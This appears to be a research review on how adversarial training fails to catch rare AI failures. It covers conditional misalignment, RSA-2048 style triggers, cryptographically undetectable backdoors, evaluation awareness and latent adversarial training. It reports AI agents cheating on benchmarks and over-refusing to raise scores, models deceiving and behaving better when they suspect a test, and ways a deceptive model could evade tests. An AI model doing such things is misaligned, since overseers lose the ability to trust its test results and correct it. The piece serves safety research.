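Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods as cheating. In ten of these, the agent had built training data that copied a benchmark's format, but none of the ten reached the top three in its search. Other methods improved the jailbreak scores by making the model refuse almost everything, until the researchers began rejecting methods that refused too many harmless requests.

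The fixes reduced the failures but did not eliminate them. In one check, an AI auditor invented new conversations to provoke the failure, and a judge scored the worst behaviour in each from 1 to 10 (worst). The chosen method against prompt injection lowered the average score from 8.7 to 2.1. For deception, the average fell only from 7.5 to about 5.7, and a method from the middle of the rankings did just as well.

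These tests measure something closer to r than to g. Chen and colleagues chose hidden benchmarks with the same underlying mechanism as the ones in the search, because a fix for one mechanism may not work on another. For example, a model that lies under pressure and a model that lies on instruction may need different fixes. They list unknown or very rare failures among the limits of their approach, since an agent cannot improve a score that nobody has devised. The version on Anthropic's blog has a less cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

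*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises the related worry that AI agents doing alignment research could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, which would leave developers confident in an unsafe system. Chen and colleagues avoided part of this problem by choosing tasks where a benchmark measures whether a fix works. The problem remains for whatever the benchmarks don't cover.

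A fix can also make other failures worse, in which case g is negative. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) studies a method that trains a model to behave the same way across different versions of a prompt. Across seven variants, the method reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) in 63 per cent of 175 comparisons. It reduced sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in only 25 per cent of 174, and increased it overall. There are older examples from image classifiers. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* notes that making them more resistant to one type of attack can make them less resistant to another. Developers therefore have to test again, after each round of training, for failures they have already fixed.

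### Do malign failures have a common cause?

The case for optimism is that g may be much higher for malign failures, the only ones Christiano wants a guarantee against. A system can misread inputs in many unrelated ways, but if it does harm competently in many different situations, a single aim or disposition may cause all of it. Training that changed this aim or disposition would then remove the five kinds of failure the adversary missed along with the 95 it found, and the adversary might need to find far fewer than 95.

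Emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025, is some evidence that failures have common causes. They trained language models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, praising Nazis and giving dangerous medical advice. One interpretation is that the training gave the models a generally bad character. If narrow training can create many failures at once, perhaps it can also remove many.

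Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested several proposed fixes and found that the character could persist after them. In one experiment, they took GPT-4o models trained on insecure code and trained them further on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. Misbehaviour on the standard questions fell almost to zero. When asked to answer in the form of code, the models misbehaved 0.41 per cent of the time, about ten times as often as on the standard questions.

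Mixing good and bad examples in a single round of training had a similar effect. The team trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which 20 per cent were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip. The bad behaviour all came from the poisonous fish recipes and went well beyond recipes, but it appeared only in contexts that resembled that training data.

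So fixing one failure does not guarantee fixing others with the same cause. A model can keep the disposition and learn where not to show it, as the models in *Sleeper Agents* did. Even the lower rate of 0.41 per cent would matter in a high-stakes setting. If one request in a million had the code-like form, a billion requests would produce about four failures at that rate.

These experiments give less reason to doubt an adversary than to doubt the fixes. The fixes were ordinary good examples, and nobody searched for the contexts in which the bad behaviour survived. Those contexts were obviously connected to the training data, which developers normally have, so an adversary could start by trying cues from that data. Dubiński and colleagues also found that including the model's reasoning in the training data reduced the hidden misbehaviour but did not eliminate it. That agrees with Anthropic's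 experience that reasons carry over better than examples.

On present evidence, g is sometimes well above zero but far below the level that would let developers ignore the kinds of failure they have not found. Anthropic's factor of three would reduce the 500 failures from the five missed kinds to about 170, but the target in the example requires a factor of 50,000. Malign failures may be easier to remove together than the failures in these studies, many of which researchers planted or measured in small models, but no experiment has yet shown a reduction that large.

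Developers can estimate g for their own system by withholding a few of the known kinds from training and testing for them afterwards. But the known kinds are probably the easier ones to find, and training may affect them differently from the kinds the adversary missed. The test also needs many trials. Suppose inputs of a withheld kind cause a failure half the time before training. To show that training on the other kinds has reduced this rate 50,000-fold, to one in 100,000, the developers would need about 300,000 trials without a failure, by the rule of three, and as many again for each other kind they withheld.

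## Can some failures stay out of reach of any search over inputs?

Developers who withhold known kinds of failure from training learn only about kinds that somebody has already found. There may also be failing inputs that no adversary, however skilled, can find before deployment, because nobody can write them down yet.

### The RSA-2048 example

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge. It is the product of two primes that nobody has published. Multiplying two primes is easy, but recovering them from the product is hard. Anyone can check that 59 × 61 is 3,599, but someone given only 3,599 has to try one divisor after another. At 617 digits, a computer can still do the check in a fraction of a second, but no known method on existing computers would finish the search.

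Christiano used this gap to construct a model that adversarial training cannot fix, an example Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* also discusses. The model stores the number RSA-2048 in its weights and checks each input for two numbers whose product is RSA-2048. It does as much harm as it can if it finds them, and otherwise does what its developers want.

Suppose the adversary can read the weights and understands this rule. It knows what a failing input looks like, but to produce one it has to factor RSA-2048. Guessing is hopeless, since there are roughly 10³⁰⁵ primes of the right length, and the model multiplies each pair itself and ignores wrong ones. Gradients won't help either, because if following them led to the factors, that would be a fast method of factoring large numbers, and nobody knows of one that works this way.

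The adversary therefore never finds a failing input, so the developers have none to train on and the model passes. Some years later, somebody with a better computer or method publishes the factors. Every copy of the model whose input includes this news then misbehaves, perhaps on the same day.

Before publication, the deployment failure rate is practically zero, while the worst-case failure rate is one. Random tests would measure the deployment rate correctly, but publication changes the distribution of inputs and makes that measurement useless.

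The RSA-2048 example is an argument against the version of adversarial training in which the adversary must produce an input that can be run. A developer who had read the rule in the weights would not deploy the model, even without knowing the factors. Christiano responded by letting the adversary describe an input instead, for example as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048".

### Conditions that are easier to check than to produce

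Hubinger points out that factoring is only one of many conditions a model could use. To avoid being caught, a model can make its misbehaviour depend on any condition that is easier to check for in a given input than to bring about. His most ordinary example is the date. If the training data include a lot of web text, the date is a good guide to whether the model is still in training, and the model could behave well until a date after training ends.

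A date alone would be a poor trigger, since an adversary can type any date. The model could also require months of news, prices and software releases that fit together. But an adversary could invent these too, and the model has no independent way to confirm events that happened after its training. This trigger would therefore be weaker than the factors of RSA-2048, which the model can check by multiplying them. The most secure triggers are those the model can verify by calculation, such as the solution to a puzzle, the result of a computation too large for present machines, or a message signed with a secret key.

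For some conditions, nobody knows for certain whether a failing input exists. Hash functions turn a text of any length into a short string of digits, and cryptographers design them so that nobody can work backwards from the string to the text. A model could fail only on a text whose hash is all zeros. Such a text very probably exists, but nobody has proved it, whereas the adversary can prove that a failing input exists for RSA-2048 because mathematicians know that the number is not prime. This is a problem for any scheme that requires the adversary to show that the failure could really happen.

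Hubinger also describes a model that can fail without having chosen a condition in advance. It behaves well only because of a gap in its reasoning, and would start to deceive its overseers if it had more time to think or more information about its situation. Any input that fills the gap would cause a failure. The overseer therefore has to establish both that the model behaves acceptably now and that it would continue to do so in every situation that might change its reasoning. Any other AI systems in the environment may search for such situations on purpose.

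### Misbehaving at random

A model that misbehaves at random, at a very low rate, has no trigger to find. More testing helps with such a model if the tests closely resemble real use, but it does not help with a model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048. Developers can fall back on the clean-test formula once they have ruled out triggers by other means, since even a great many clean tests do not rule them out.

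Hubinger points out that even the random case can be worse than the formula suggests. Some inputs may matter more to the model than others, and it may misbehave more often on those. If misbehaviour on those inputs also does the most damage, the average rate understates the risk. For example, a model might misbehave on one in ten billion ordinary requests, but on one in a thousand requests that give it control over a power station. If one request in a hundred million gives it that control, the average rate is still only about one in nine billion.

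### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

RSA-2048 is an illustration, but cryptographers have proved theorems about similar constructions. They study backdoors, which are hidden changes to a model that make it behave differently on inputs carrying a secret trigger. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays a dishonest company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves it. The bank wants to know whether it has received such a classifier.

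Their first construction works on any classifier and uses digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key, which produces a signature for a message, and a public key, which lets anyone check that the signature is valid. The company adds a signature check that runs alongside the classifier and treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. An ordinary application almost never contains a valid signature by chance, so the classifier decides as usual. When the check succeeds, the backdoor overrides the classifier and outputs whatever the company wants.

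The security proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Cryptographers generally believe they do, though nobody has proved it. If they do, no efficient procedure can find a single input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, even if the bank has the altered classifier's complete description. The bank is then in the same position as the adversary who has read the RSA-2048 rule. It may recognise the signature check in the code, which Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide, but it can't trigger the backdoor.

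Seeing many inputs that trigger the signature backdoor also doesn't help anyone produce a new one, which matters for training on examples. If the bank caught a hundred fraudulent applications, its adversary still could not write another. In the earlier example with 100 kinds of failure, the hope was that a few failures of one kind would help the adversary find others of that kind. Here, known failures don't help the adversary find more, even though all the failures have the same cause.

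A second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who can inspect everything. It applies to random Fourier features, a simple type of network with one hidden layer. The training algorithm draws that layer's weights at random and trains only the output weights. The dishonest company runs this exact algorithm on the bank's unaltered data and tampers only with the random numbers. It draws them from a distribution that looks like ordinary noise but contains a faint periodic pattern along a secret direction. Adding the secret key to an input flips the sign of every hidden feature, which flips the classifier's answer.

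Even with all the weights and the training data, the bank could not distinguish this network from an honestly trained one without solving a problem at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, or grids of points in many dimensions. Modern cryptography already relies on these problems being hard. A similar construction for another kind of one-layer network relies on the difficulty of finding a hidden cluster in a large random graph. Both proofs cover small, unusual networks that receive little training after the random draw. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor could survive the long training that large networks undergo. The second construction is easier to copy than the first, since a single pair of inputs, one clean and one triggered, reveals the key.

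Undetectable backdoors are a serious problem for adversarial training if the developers do not trust whoever trained the model. Even if a training method produced classifiers with no adversarial examples, an undetectable backdoor for that method would yield a second classifier in which every input has an adversarial example close by, and no efficient test could tell the two apart. A tester therefore could not compute a sound certificate of robustness from the finished classifier.

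Retraining may not help either. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to convert any neural network into one of similar size that gives the same answers but that gradient descent, the standard training method, can't change, whatever the training objective. Even if the adversary somehow obtained a trigger, ordinary training on it would leave such a network unchanged. Developers could notice that training had no effect and start again with a new network.

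The same authors offer a partial defence that does not require finding the backdoor. The bank runs the classifier on several copies of each input, adds different random noise to each copy, and averages the answers, so that a very small alteration no longer makes a difference. The noise must be larger than the alteration, and more noise makes the classifier less accurate. An attacker who knows how much noise the bank adds can prepare a larger alteration. The defence also does little against a trigger made of ordinary text, like the factors of RSA-2048, because such a trigger isn't a slight alteration of an existing input.

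### Recognising the trigger when it arrives

Finding a trigger in advance is one task. Recognising it when it turns up in real use might be easier, and would be enough if the system could then refuse to act. The Alignment Research Center, or ARC, made this the subject of a formal game. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, define it for functions that answer 0 or 1:

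1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from some class of functions.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on the trigger, and may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each half the time, and has to say which.

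The defender sees the complete description of the function it receives. The attacker is not allowed to choose the trigger, because that would make defence impossible. An attacker that chose the trigger could pick any two functions that differ on a few inputs, call one of them the original, and use one of those inputs as the trigger. The defender would then have no way to tell whether it had received the original or the altered function.

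If the defender has unlimited computing time, the result depends on the VC dimension of the class of functions. This is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function giving every possible combination of answers, and it governs how many examples a learner needs. For neural networks it is roughly comparable to the number of parameters. The best confidence the defender can achieve is

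$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1-\Theta(\mathrm{VC}\cdot\varepsilon)\right),$$

where Θ hides a constant factor. The defender wins almost always if ε is much smaller than 1/VC, and may do no better than a coin toss if it is larger.

The defender wins by relearning the function from a limited number of examples. The defender runs the suspect function on random inputs, few enough that they probably include none where f and f* differ. A model trained on the resulting outputs predicts f's output on the input being checked. The defender repeats this with new samples, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and raises an alarm if the vote differs from the suspect function's output on that input.

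For example, if the VC dimension is one billion and a backdoor affects one input in a trillion, the constants in the proof by Christiano and colleagues put the defender's chance of error at about 1.5 per cent. But each of the many repetitions uses about 200 billion examples, and the proof's learning method takes time exponential in the length of the input. The result shows that the information needed for defence is available, but not whether extracting it is feasible.

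With a realistic limit on computing time, the answer can reverse. If an efficient algorithm can learn every function in a class, that class has an efficient defence. But if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defence for the class of all circuits of reasonable size, which are about as expressive as neural networks. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two programs with the same behaviour it came from.

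The attacker starts with a function whose answers look random but are determined by a secret key. The attacker then alters the key so that it works on every input except the trigger, writes the wrong answer for the trigger directly into the program, and scrambles the whole program. The result differs from the original function only on the trigger. Even a defender who has the trigger and the complete program can detect the change only negligibly better than by guessing.

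This is worse than the RSA-2048 case, where anyone who saw the factors in an input could recognise them. But it depends on the answer, 0 or 1, showing no sign of being wrong. An overseer who could judge whether each answer was right would not need to detect the trigger, though the high-stakes setting assumes that nobody can check every output during deployment.

Christiano and colleagues also found that decision trees are easy to defend. A decision tree reaches its answer through a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the input. To change the answer for very few inputs, the attacker needs a long branch, because each additional question halves the number of inputs that reach its end. When all inputs are equally likely, the defender can raise an alarm if an input travels too far down the tree. This takes no more time than running the tree once. The defence uses the steps by which the tree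 reached its answer, which are not part of a search over inputs and outputs. It is still unknown whether similar checks exist for richer classes of functions.

### Would training ever produce such a trigger?

Someone designed each of these backdoors, and the company in the loan example is hostile, competent and free to write anything into the model. The obvious objection is that a developer who trains a model honestly has no such enemy, and nobody has shown gradient descent producing an obfuscated program or a signature check by accident. The RSA-2048 rule seems especially unlikely to arise that way. Nobody has the factors, so no training example could contain them, and training could never have rewarded the model for reacting to them.

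A theoretical result in Kaneko (2026), *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, supports part of the objection. The paper considers attackers who can affect the model only through the labels of its training examples. They mark some inputs as triggers, and the attack succeeds only if the model learns the rule behind the marks from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training process and learn the rule too. Such attackers therefore can't install a rule that is too hard for an efficient algorithm to learn.

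Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, using two rules of the same form, each with its own secret key. In the easy version, the key was a single position in the input. As the number of examples grew, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. In the hard version, learning the key meant solving a standard cryptographic problem, and both the attacker and the defender stayed at chance. No setting produced a backdoor that worked for the attacker and that the defender could not reconstruct.

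The theorem offers limited reassurance because it assumes the defender already has labelled examples of triggers. Kaneko states that the result does not cover detecting that a backdoor exists or finding a first trigger, yet an adversary needs to find that first trigger before deployment. The theorem also excludes attackers who write to the weights or tamper with the random numbers, as in the constructions by Goldwasser's team.

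ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* examines how far the theorems apply to a model that behaves well in training to gain an opportunity to misbehave later. The analogy treats the training process as the attacker, the well-behaved model developers wanted as f, and the deceptive model they got as f*. An attacker without limits always wins, so the theory has to restrict the attacker. This weakens the analogy, because any particular restriction may not hold in real training.

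ARC's own game is restricted to triggers chosen at random. The defender's winning strategy requires the trigger to appear in only a tiny share of ordinary inputs, which is plausible because a deceptive model that misbehaved more often would have revealed itself during training. But the strategy also relies on the random choice, which is the game's least realistic assumption, so ARC doubts that it would work in practice. A deceptive model selects its trigger by reasoning about its situation, and a new model trained to imitate it might come to reason the same way.

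ARC accepts that ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as the cryptographic construction in the impossibility result, but replies that a trained network may be obfuscated in a looser sense. Interpretability researchers still can't explain most of what neural networks do, so a rule can go unnoticed even if nobody deliberately scrambled it. Developers have an advantage over the bank because they can watch the entire training process. In the formal construction, a defender with the secret key would easily detect the backdoor, and ARC hopes that a record of training could serve a similar purpose to the key.

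Whether a model could adopt a rule without seeing examples of it depends on the kind of model. Nothing in training could teach a simple pattern-matcher to react to the factors of RSA-2048. A model that can already multiply, plan and reason about whether it is in training could decide on such a rule without having seen an example, as a person can decide today what to do if they win the lottery. It is unknown whether any model would do so, and the theorems show only that a search over inputs cannot rule it out. A model with hidden aims would have little reason to use cryptography if it could already recognise tests by simpler signs.

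### Telling tests from real use

Tests often contain signs that they are tests. The scenario may be too neat, the temptation too obvious, the company's name invented, or the files in a simulated computer all a few minutes old. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to notice such signs. It gives a model the same protection as a cryptographic trigger whenever the developers can't imitate real use well enough.

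Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, measured how well models distinguish tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Their score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing gives 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, below the 0.92 of a human comparison group. Both people and models did better on tasks where an AI agent takes a series of actions than on plain conversations, which is unfortunate because agents have more opportunity to do serious harm.

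Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI studied this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking instructions or doing badly in a test on purpose. Across 26 sets of tests unlike the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test. When the researchers manipulated this belief, the model took covert actions less often if it thought it was being tested and more often if it did not. They could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the model recognising tests.

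Anthropic reported a related problem in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, also from September 2025. The model said it suspected a test in about 13 per cent of its conversations with an automated auditor. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity they associated with this suspicion, misbehaviour increased in some cases. Such counts give only a lower limit on how often a model notices a test, because it can notice one without saying so.

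These measurements do not show that any of the models was hiding a goal. A model may behave better in an obvious test because the test cues it to follow the rules. Either way, failures that occur in real use do not appear when the adversary searches for them.

A model that can detect tests can greatly increase the number of tests needed. Suppose it classifies only one test in a hundred as real use and behaves perfectly in the others. An adversary whose inputs would have given a speed-up of 300,000, enough to cover a billion uses with a million tests, then has an effective speed-up of 3,000 and needs a hundred million tests. This assumes that the tests classified as real use are as dangerous as the rest. They may well be the least dangerous, in which case the adversary would need even more tests.

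A model that is trying to avoid detection can do even better by waiting for one sign that tests never contain, so it doesn't have to classify every input correctly. If the sign appears in one of every 100,000 real uses, it will appear about 10,000 times in a billion uses, but tests without it will reveal no failures, however many are run. Training against failures found in recognisable tests can also teach a model to spot tests more reliably, much as the models in *Sleeper Agents* learned to recognise their triggers.

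Developers can take their tests from real traffic. In *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations* (2025), OpenAI researchers took past ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, deleted the last answer, and had a new model write a replacement. The new model seldom treated these conversations as tests, but it often recognized artificial scenarios as tests. The method suits conversations best. For an agent, developers also have to imitate every website, file and program that responds to its actions, and any of these can reveal the test. Old traffic also can't contain events that happened after it was collected, so it can't protect against triggers that depend on the date.

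Taking tests from real traffic also gives up most of the adversary's advantage, because a random sample of past conversations has a speed-up close to one. An adversary gains speed by seeking out unusual situations, which are the most likely to make a model suspicious. The adversary could start from a real conversation and change as little as possible, but each change that makes a failure more likely may also make the conversation less believable.

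Developers can also make real use look more like a test, for example by removing dates from inputs or by running the deployed model inside the same software they use for testing. A model that could never be sure it was in real use would have to behave well everywhere or risk misbehaving in front of its developers. Keeping a model unsure is hard, because users will keep supplying material that no test contained, and the model needs to read that material to do its job.

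## Does attacking activations instead of inputs make the search easier?

An adversary that searches for inputs cannot write every input that would make the model fail. For example, it cannot write one that contains the factors of RSA-2048, which nobody can yet produce. Christiano responded with relaxed adversarial training, which makes the adversary's task easier by letting it describe a failing situation without constructing it, or change the model's activations directly. But the overseer then has to work out what the model would do in a situation nobody can construct, or what it should do in an internal state that might never occur in a real situation.

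### Describing an input instead of writing it

Christiano calls such a description a pseudo-input. It is a condition that an input may or may not satisfy, so one pseudo-input can cover many inputs. Redwood gave the example of a model that fails when it sees a valid Bitcoin blockchain long enough to suggest that the year is 2030. Extending Bitcoin's blockchain, which is a public record of transactions, takes an enormous amount of computation. An adversary that had found this rule inside the model could not do years of that computation in advance, but it could submit the words "an input that contains a valid blockchain reaching 2030" and leave the overseer to judge how the model would respond.

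*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* reports two requirements that Christiano set for pseudo-inputs. A model must still be able to behave acceptably on every pseudo-input reasonably easily, and if it behaves unacceptably on some pseudo-input, the adversary must be able to find such a pseudo-input easily. The adversary may use "an input that contains X", but it may not ask about whichever inputs would make the model want to kill everyone, because that description assumes the failure it is supposed to test for, and even a good model could not pass.

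If the adversary may submit only complete inputs, a good model can pass, but so can a model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, which the adversary can't feasibly compute. Letting the adversary also submit descriptions of inputs makes bad models easier to catch, but each kind of description allowed also makes it harder for a good model to pass.

### Hubinger's penalty

Hubinger wanted to avoid drawing this line by hand. In the simplest version of his scheme, the overseer is a person who can consult the model M, a combination he calls an amplified model. During training, the overseer proposes a pseudo-input on which M is particularly likely to act unacceptably, then judges whether M would in fact do so. M receives a penalty of one if the overseer judges that it would, and zero otherwise.

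This penalty is the same for a far-fetched situation as for a likely one. Hubinger therefore replaced the yes or no with a product of two probabilities. If the adversary proposes the pseudo-input α, the penalty is

$$L_M = P\big(\alpha(x)\mid x\sim \text{deploy}\big)\cdot P\big(C(M,x)\mid \alpha(x),\,x\sim \text{deploy}\big).$$

The first factor is the probability that an input drawn from deployment fits the description. The second is the probability that M behaves unacceptably on an input that fits. The overseer has to estimate both.

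Suppose that one use in ten billion will contain the factors of RSA-2048, and that the overseer, having read the model's rule, is 90 per cent sure the model would misbehave on such an input. The penalty is the product of these two probabilities, 9 × 10⁻¹¹, which is nine times the highest failure rate that keeps the risk of a failure across a billion uses to 1 per cent. The unfair description about wanting to kill everyone no longer has to be banned, because a good model's probability of meeting such inputs is close to zero, and so is its penalty.

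The product is the probability that an input both fits the description and causes a failure. It therefore can't exceed the deployment failure rate, and it equals that rate only if the description covers all the failures. A model with 100 unrelated triggers, each with a product of 10⁻¹¹, fails at a rate of 10⁻⁹, but an adversary that describes one trigger at a time will never report a penalty above 10⁻¹¹.

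The adversary could cover every failure by submitting the pseudo-input "an input on which M is unacceptable". Hubinger allows this, but the overseer would then have to estimate without help how often M fails, which is the problem the developers started with. With a more specific description, the overseer knows where to look. Hubinger also thinks developers could train the adversary better if it had its own reward for finding pseudo-inputs with a high penalty.

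The second probability is especially hard to estimate, because the overseer cannot run the model on inputs that contain the factors. Hubinger sees some reason for optimism: a condition can affect M's behaviour only if M can detect it, so an overseer built from M should contain information about the same conditions. But that information is useful only if the overseer can access it, and Hubinger concludes that the scheme is unlikely to work without much better transparency tools, which reveal what a network is computing and why.

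Hubinger's overseer starts out unsure about every model, so it doesn't have to prove that a bad model is bad, as long as that model can't convince it otherwise. But a good model has to convince the overseer that it is good, with a high degree of certainty. Hubinger thinks it is most critical that a capable model transparent enough to do this exists and isn't too hard to find.

An overseer built from the model may also share its faults. Hubinger suggests letting an older, trusted version check the newer ones. If the check finds unacceptable behaviour, developers can use binary search on the saved versions to find where it began, then retrain from just before that point. The search would take about ten checks for 1,000 saved versions. The method fails if a model can go from trustworthy to able to deceive its checker between consecutive checks.

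### Why more attacks can mean a shorter proof

Christiano compared this relaxation with verification, the attempt to prove mathematically that no input makes a system fail. The most direct proof would list every possible input with its harmless output, but that list grows exponentially with the length of the input, as does an adversary's search for a single failing input. Practical methods of proof instead reason about large sets of inputs at once. In Christiano's view, this amounts to giving the adversary more attacks to choose from, because the proof must hold for everything in the set, including things that are not real inputs.

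Suppose a program reads 100 yes-or-no answers, counts the yeses and decides what to do from the count alone. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible sets of answers. If the adversary can set the count directly, the developers need to check only 101 counts. If the adversary can choose any number between 0 and 100, including fractions, a line or two of algebra may be enough to prove the program safe.

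But now the adversary may choose 50.5. If the program would misbehave at that value, the proof fails, even though no set of answers can produce that count. The relaxed search still covers every real failure, since the adversary can choose any real count. The developers can remove false alarms like the one at 50.5 by training the program to behave well there too, provided that this doesn't harm its ordinary performance.

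Verification also needs an exact definition of failure, but in high-stakes settings a person's judgement usually defines failure. Christiano suggests extending the overseer's role so that it can judge the additional attacks, and then searching for one that succeeds. He acknowledges that finding none would no longer certify safety in the traditional sense, and would have only a subtle statistical meaning.

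### Changing the activations

The count in that program plays the role of an activation. Jermyn (2022), in *Latent Adversarial Training*, proposed applying the same relaxation to neural networks. An adversary, the Surgeon, knows exactly what the model, the Agent, is about to do and can alter its activations. Developers then train the Agent to behave well despite the interference. If a network contains a switch that turns on harmful behaviour when the factors of RSA-2048 appear, the Surgeon can flip the switch without finding the factors. In principle, it could also suppress a model's suspicion that it is being tested, so developers would not need to write a convincing test.

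Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, express the idea as a contest over a single number. They split the network into early layers f, which turn an input x into activations, and later layers g, which turn activations into an output. The loss, L, measures how far the output is from the desired one, y. Latent adversarial training solves

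$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_i\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

For each training example, the adversary looks for the change δ, of size at most ε, that raises the loss most. The developers look for weights θ that keep the loss low despite this change. Ordinary adversarial training has the same form, except that the adversary adds its change to the input x instead of the activations.

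Here the adversary accepts any bad output. In the targeted version, which *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* tests on language models, it steers toward a particular harmful answer. A round of targeted training goes as follows:

1. Take a harmful request together with two possible answers, one harmful and one a refusal.
2. Run the model on the request and record its activations at several layers.
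3. Compute how each activation would have to change to make the harmful answer more likely, and move all of them a little in that direction.
4. If the total change is now larger than ε, shrink it to ε.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a fixed number of times.
6. Keep the change in place and adjust the weights so that the model prefers the refusal.

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) implements the method for comparison with another defence. Its adversary alters activations at four places in the network, the change must stay below 6.0 in size, and each attack takes 16 steps. The whole training run takes 500 steps. After training, the model runs on its ordinary activations.

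The search over activations takes so few steps because activations vary continuously. Because text is discrete, the GCG attack needs many queries to tune even a short string, but it returns a prompt that anyone can type rather than the long list of numbers that the latent adversary returns.

### How large may the change be?

An adversary that can change activations without limit can always make the model fail. Jermyn gives the example of a model that must never write the word "kill". The adversary, which he calls the Surgeon, could push the last layer's activations toward that word, but this would reveal nothing about the model. He proposed keeping the Surgeon out of the last few layers, letting it alter perhaps 10 per cent of the activations in any other layer, and limiting the size of each change. He also wanted the Surgeon to be a simple program, so that developers would not have to worry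 about the aims of a second clever model.

The limit on the perturbation's size, ε, matters most. Suppose a model does harm whenever its activation along one direction exceeds 10. Ordinary inputs reach at most 2, and a rare trigger produces 12. To cause harm on an ordinary input, the adversary must add more than 8, so ε must exceed 8. With the limit of 6 from the example above, the activation never gets beyond 8. The model does no harm under attack, so training has nothing to correct, and the trigger still works in deployment.

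A larger ε would expose the failure, but it might also break a good model. If a good model can still interpret its input after any change smaller than 12, an ε between 8 and 12 satisfies both of Christiano's requirements. No ε satisfies both if a change of size 6 is enough to stop the model from interpreting its input. Developers don't know any of these numbers in advance, or which direction matters.

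Casper and colleagues say it is difficult to attach a meaning to ε or to choose it in a principled way. With ε set to 8, for example, the adversary could raise one activation by 8 or each of 4,096 activations by 0.125. To keep the adversary out of irrelevant states, they also hold each altered activation within the range of the unaltered ones in the same batch of examples. This could hide the failure in the toy case. If the dangerous direction is a single activation, and no activation in the batch goes above 10, the adversary can't cross the threshold however large ε is.

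A commenter on Jermyn's post raised a similar problem with the RSA-2048 model. The activation that records a successful factorisation may be very large when the factors appear and very small otherwise, so a capped change could not raise it to the larger value. The adversary could instead make smaller changes earlier in the network. In the toy case, if the layer before the switch multiplies a change by five, adding just over 1.6 there is enough. But in the RSA-2048 model, those earlier layers carry out the multiplication, and changing them to produce the success signal might be as hard as finding the factors. The commenter suggested limiting the total size of the Surgeon's changes, so that it could make a few large ones or many small ones.

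A generous limit may still not help if the switch is abrupt. Suppose it sends no signal until the activation passes 10. At 2, a slight push doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show the adversary which way to push. Random changes would do little better, because in a layer of 4,096 activations, a random change of size 20 typically moves the model only about 0.3 along any given direction. An adversary working inside the model can therefore also face a search for a rare target with no gradient to guide it, unless the switch responds at least slightly below its threshold or the developers know where to look.

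### Results on planted and unforeseen failures

Casper's team wanted to protect against failures that developers have not thought of, and did not assume that real attackers could reach the activations. In each experiment, they planted backdoors, which they call trojans, in a model. They then trained it further on clean data with latent attacks, input attacks or random changes to the activations. Finally, they tested it on ordinary examples, new kinds of attack and inputs containing the backdoor triggers.

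The image experiment gave the clearest result. The model was ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with eight backdoors, four triggered by a small patch pasted into the picture and four by a natural feature. The researchers tested it with 18 kinds of attack that they had not used in training, and compared methods by the best trade-offs each achieved between ordinary accuracy and robustness. Latent training improved on input training by 68 per cent for both the new attacks and the patches, but by only 1.5 per cent for the natural features. Training on small pixel changes often made the model more vulnerable to the other attacks than before.

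For text classification, the team trained DeBERTa-v3-large on Redwood's injury data and tested it on the adversarial snippets Redwood's contractors had written. Latent attacks on the third of its 24 layers improved the trade-off by 1.1 per cent more than attacks on the embeddings, the numbers that represent each word as it enters the network. The gain on planted backdoors was 1.0 per cent. Both gains were far smaller than Redwood had hoped for. The measure also averages over all possible thresholds, whereas Redwood cared about one very strict threshold.

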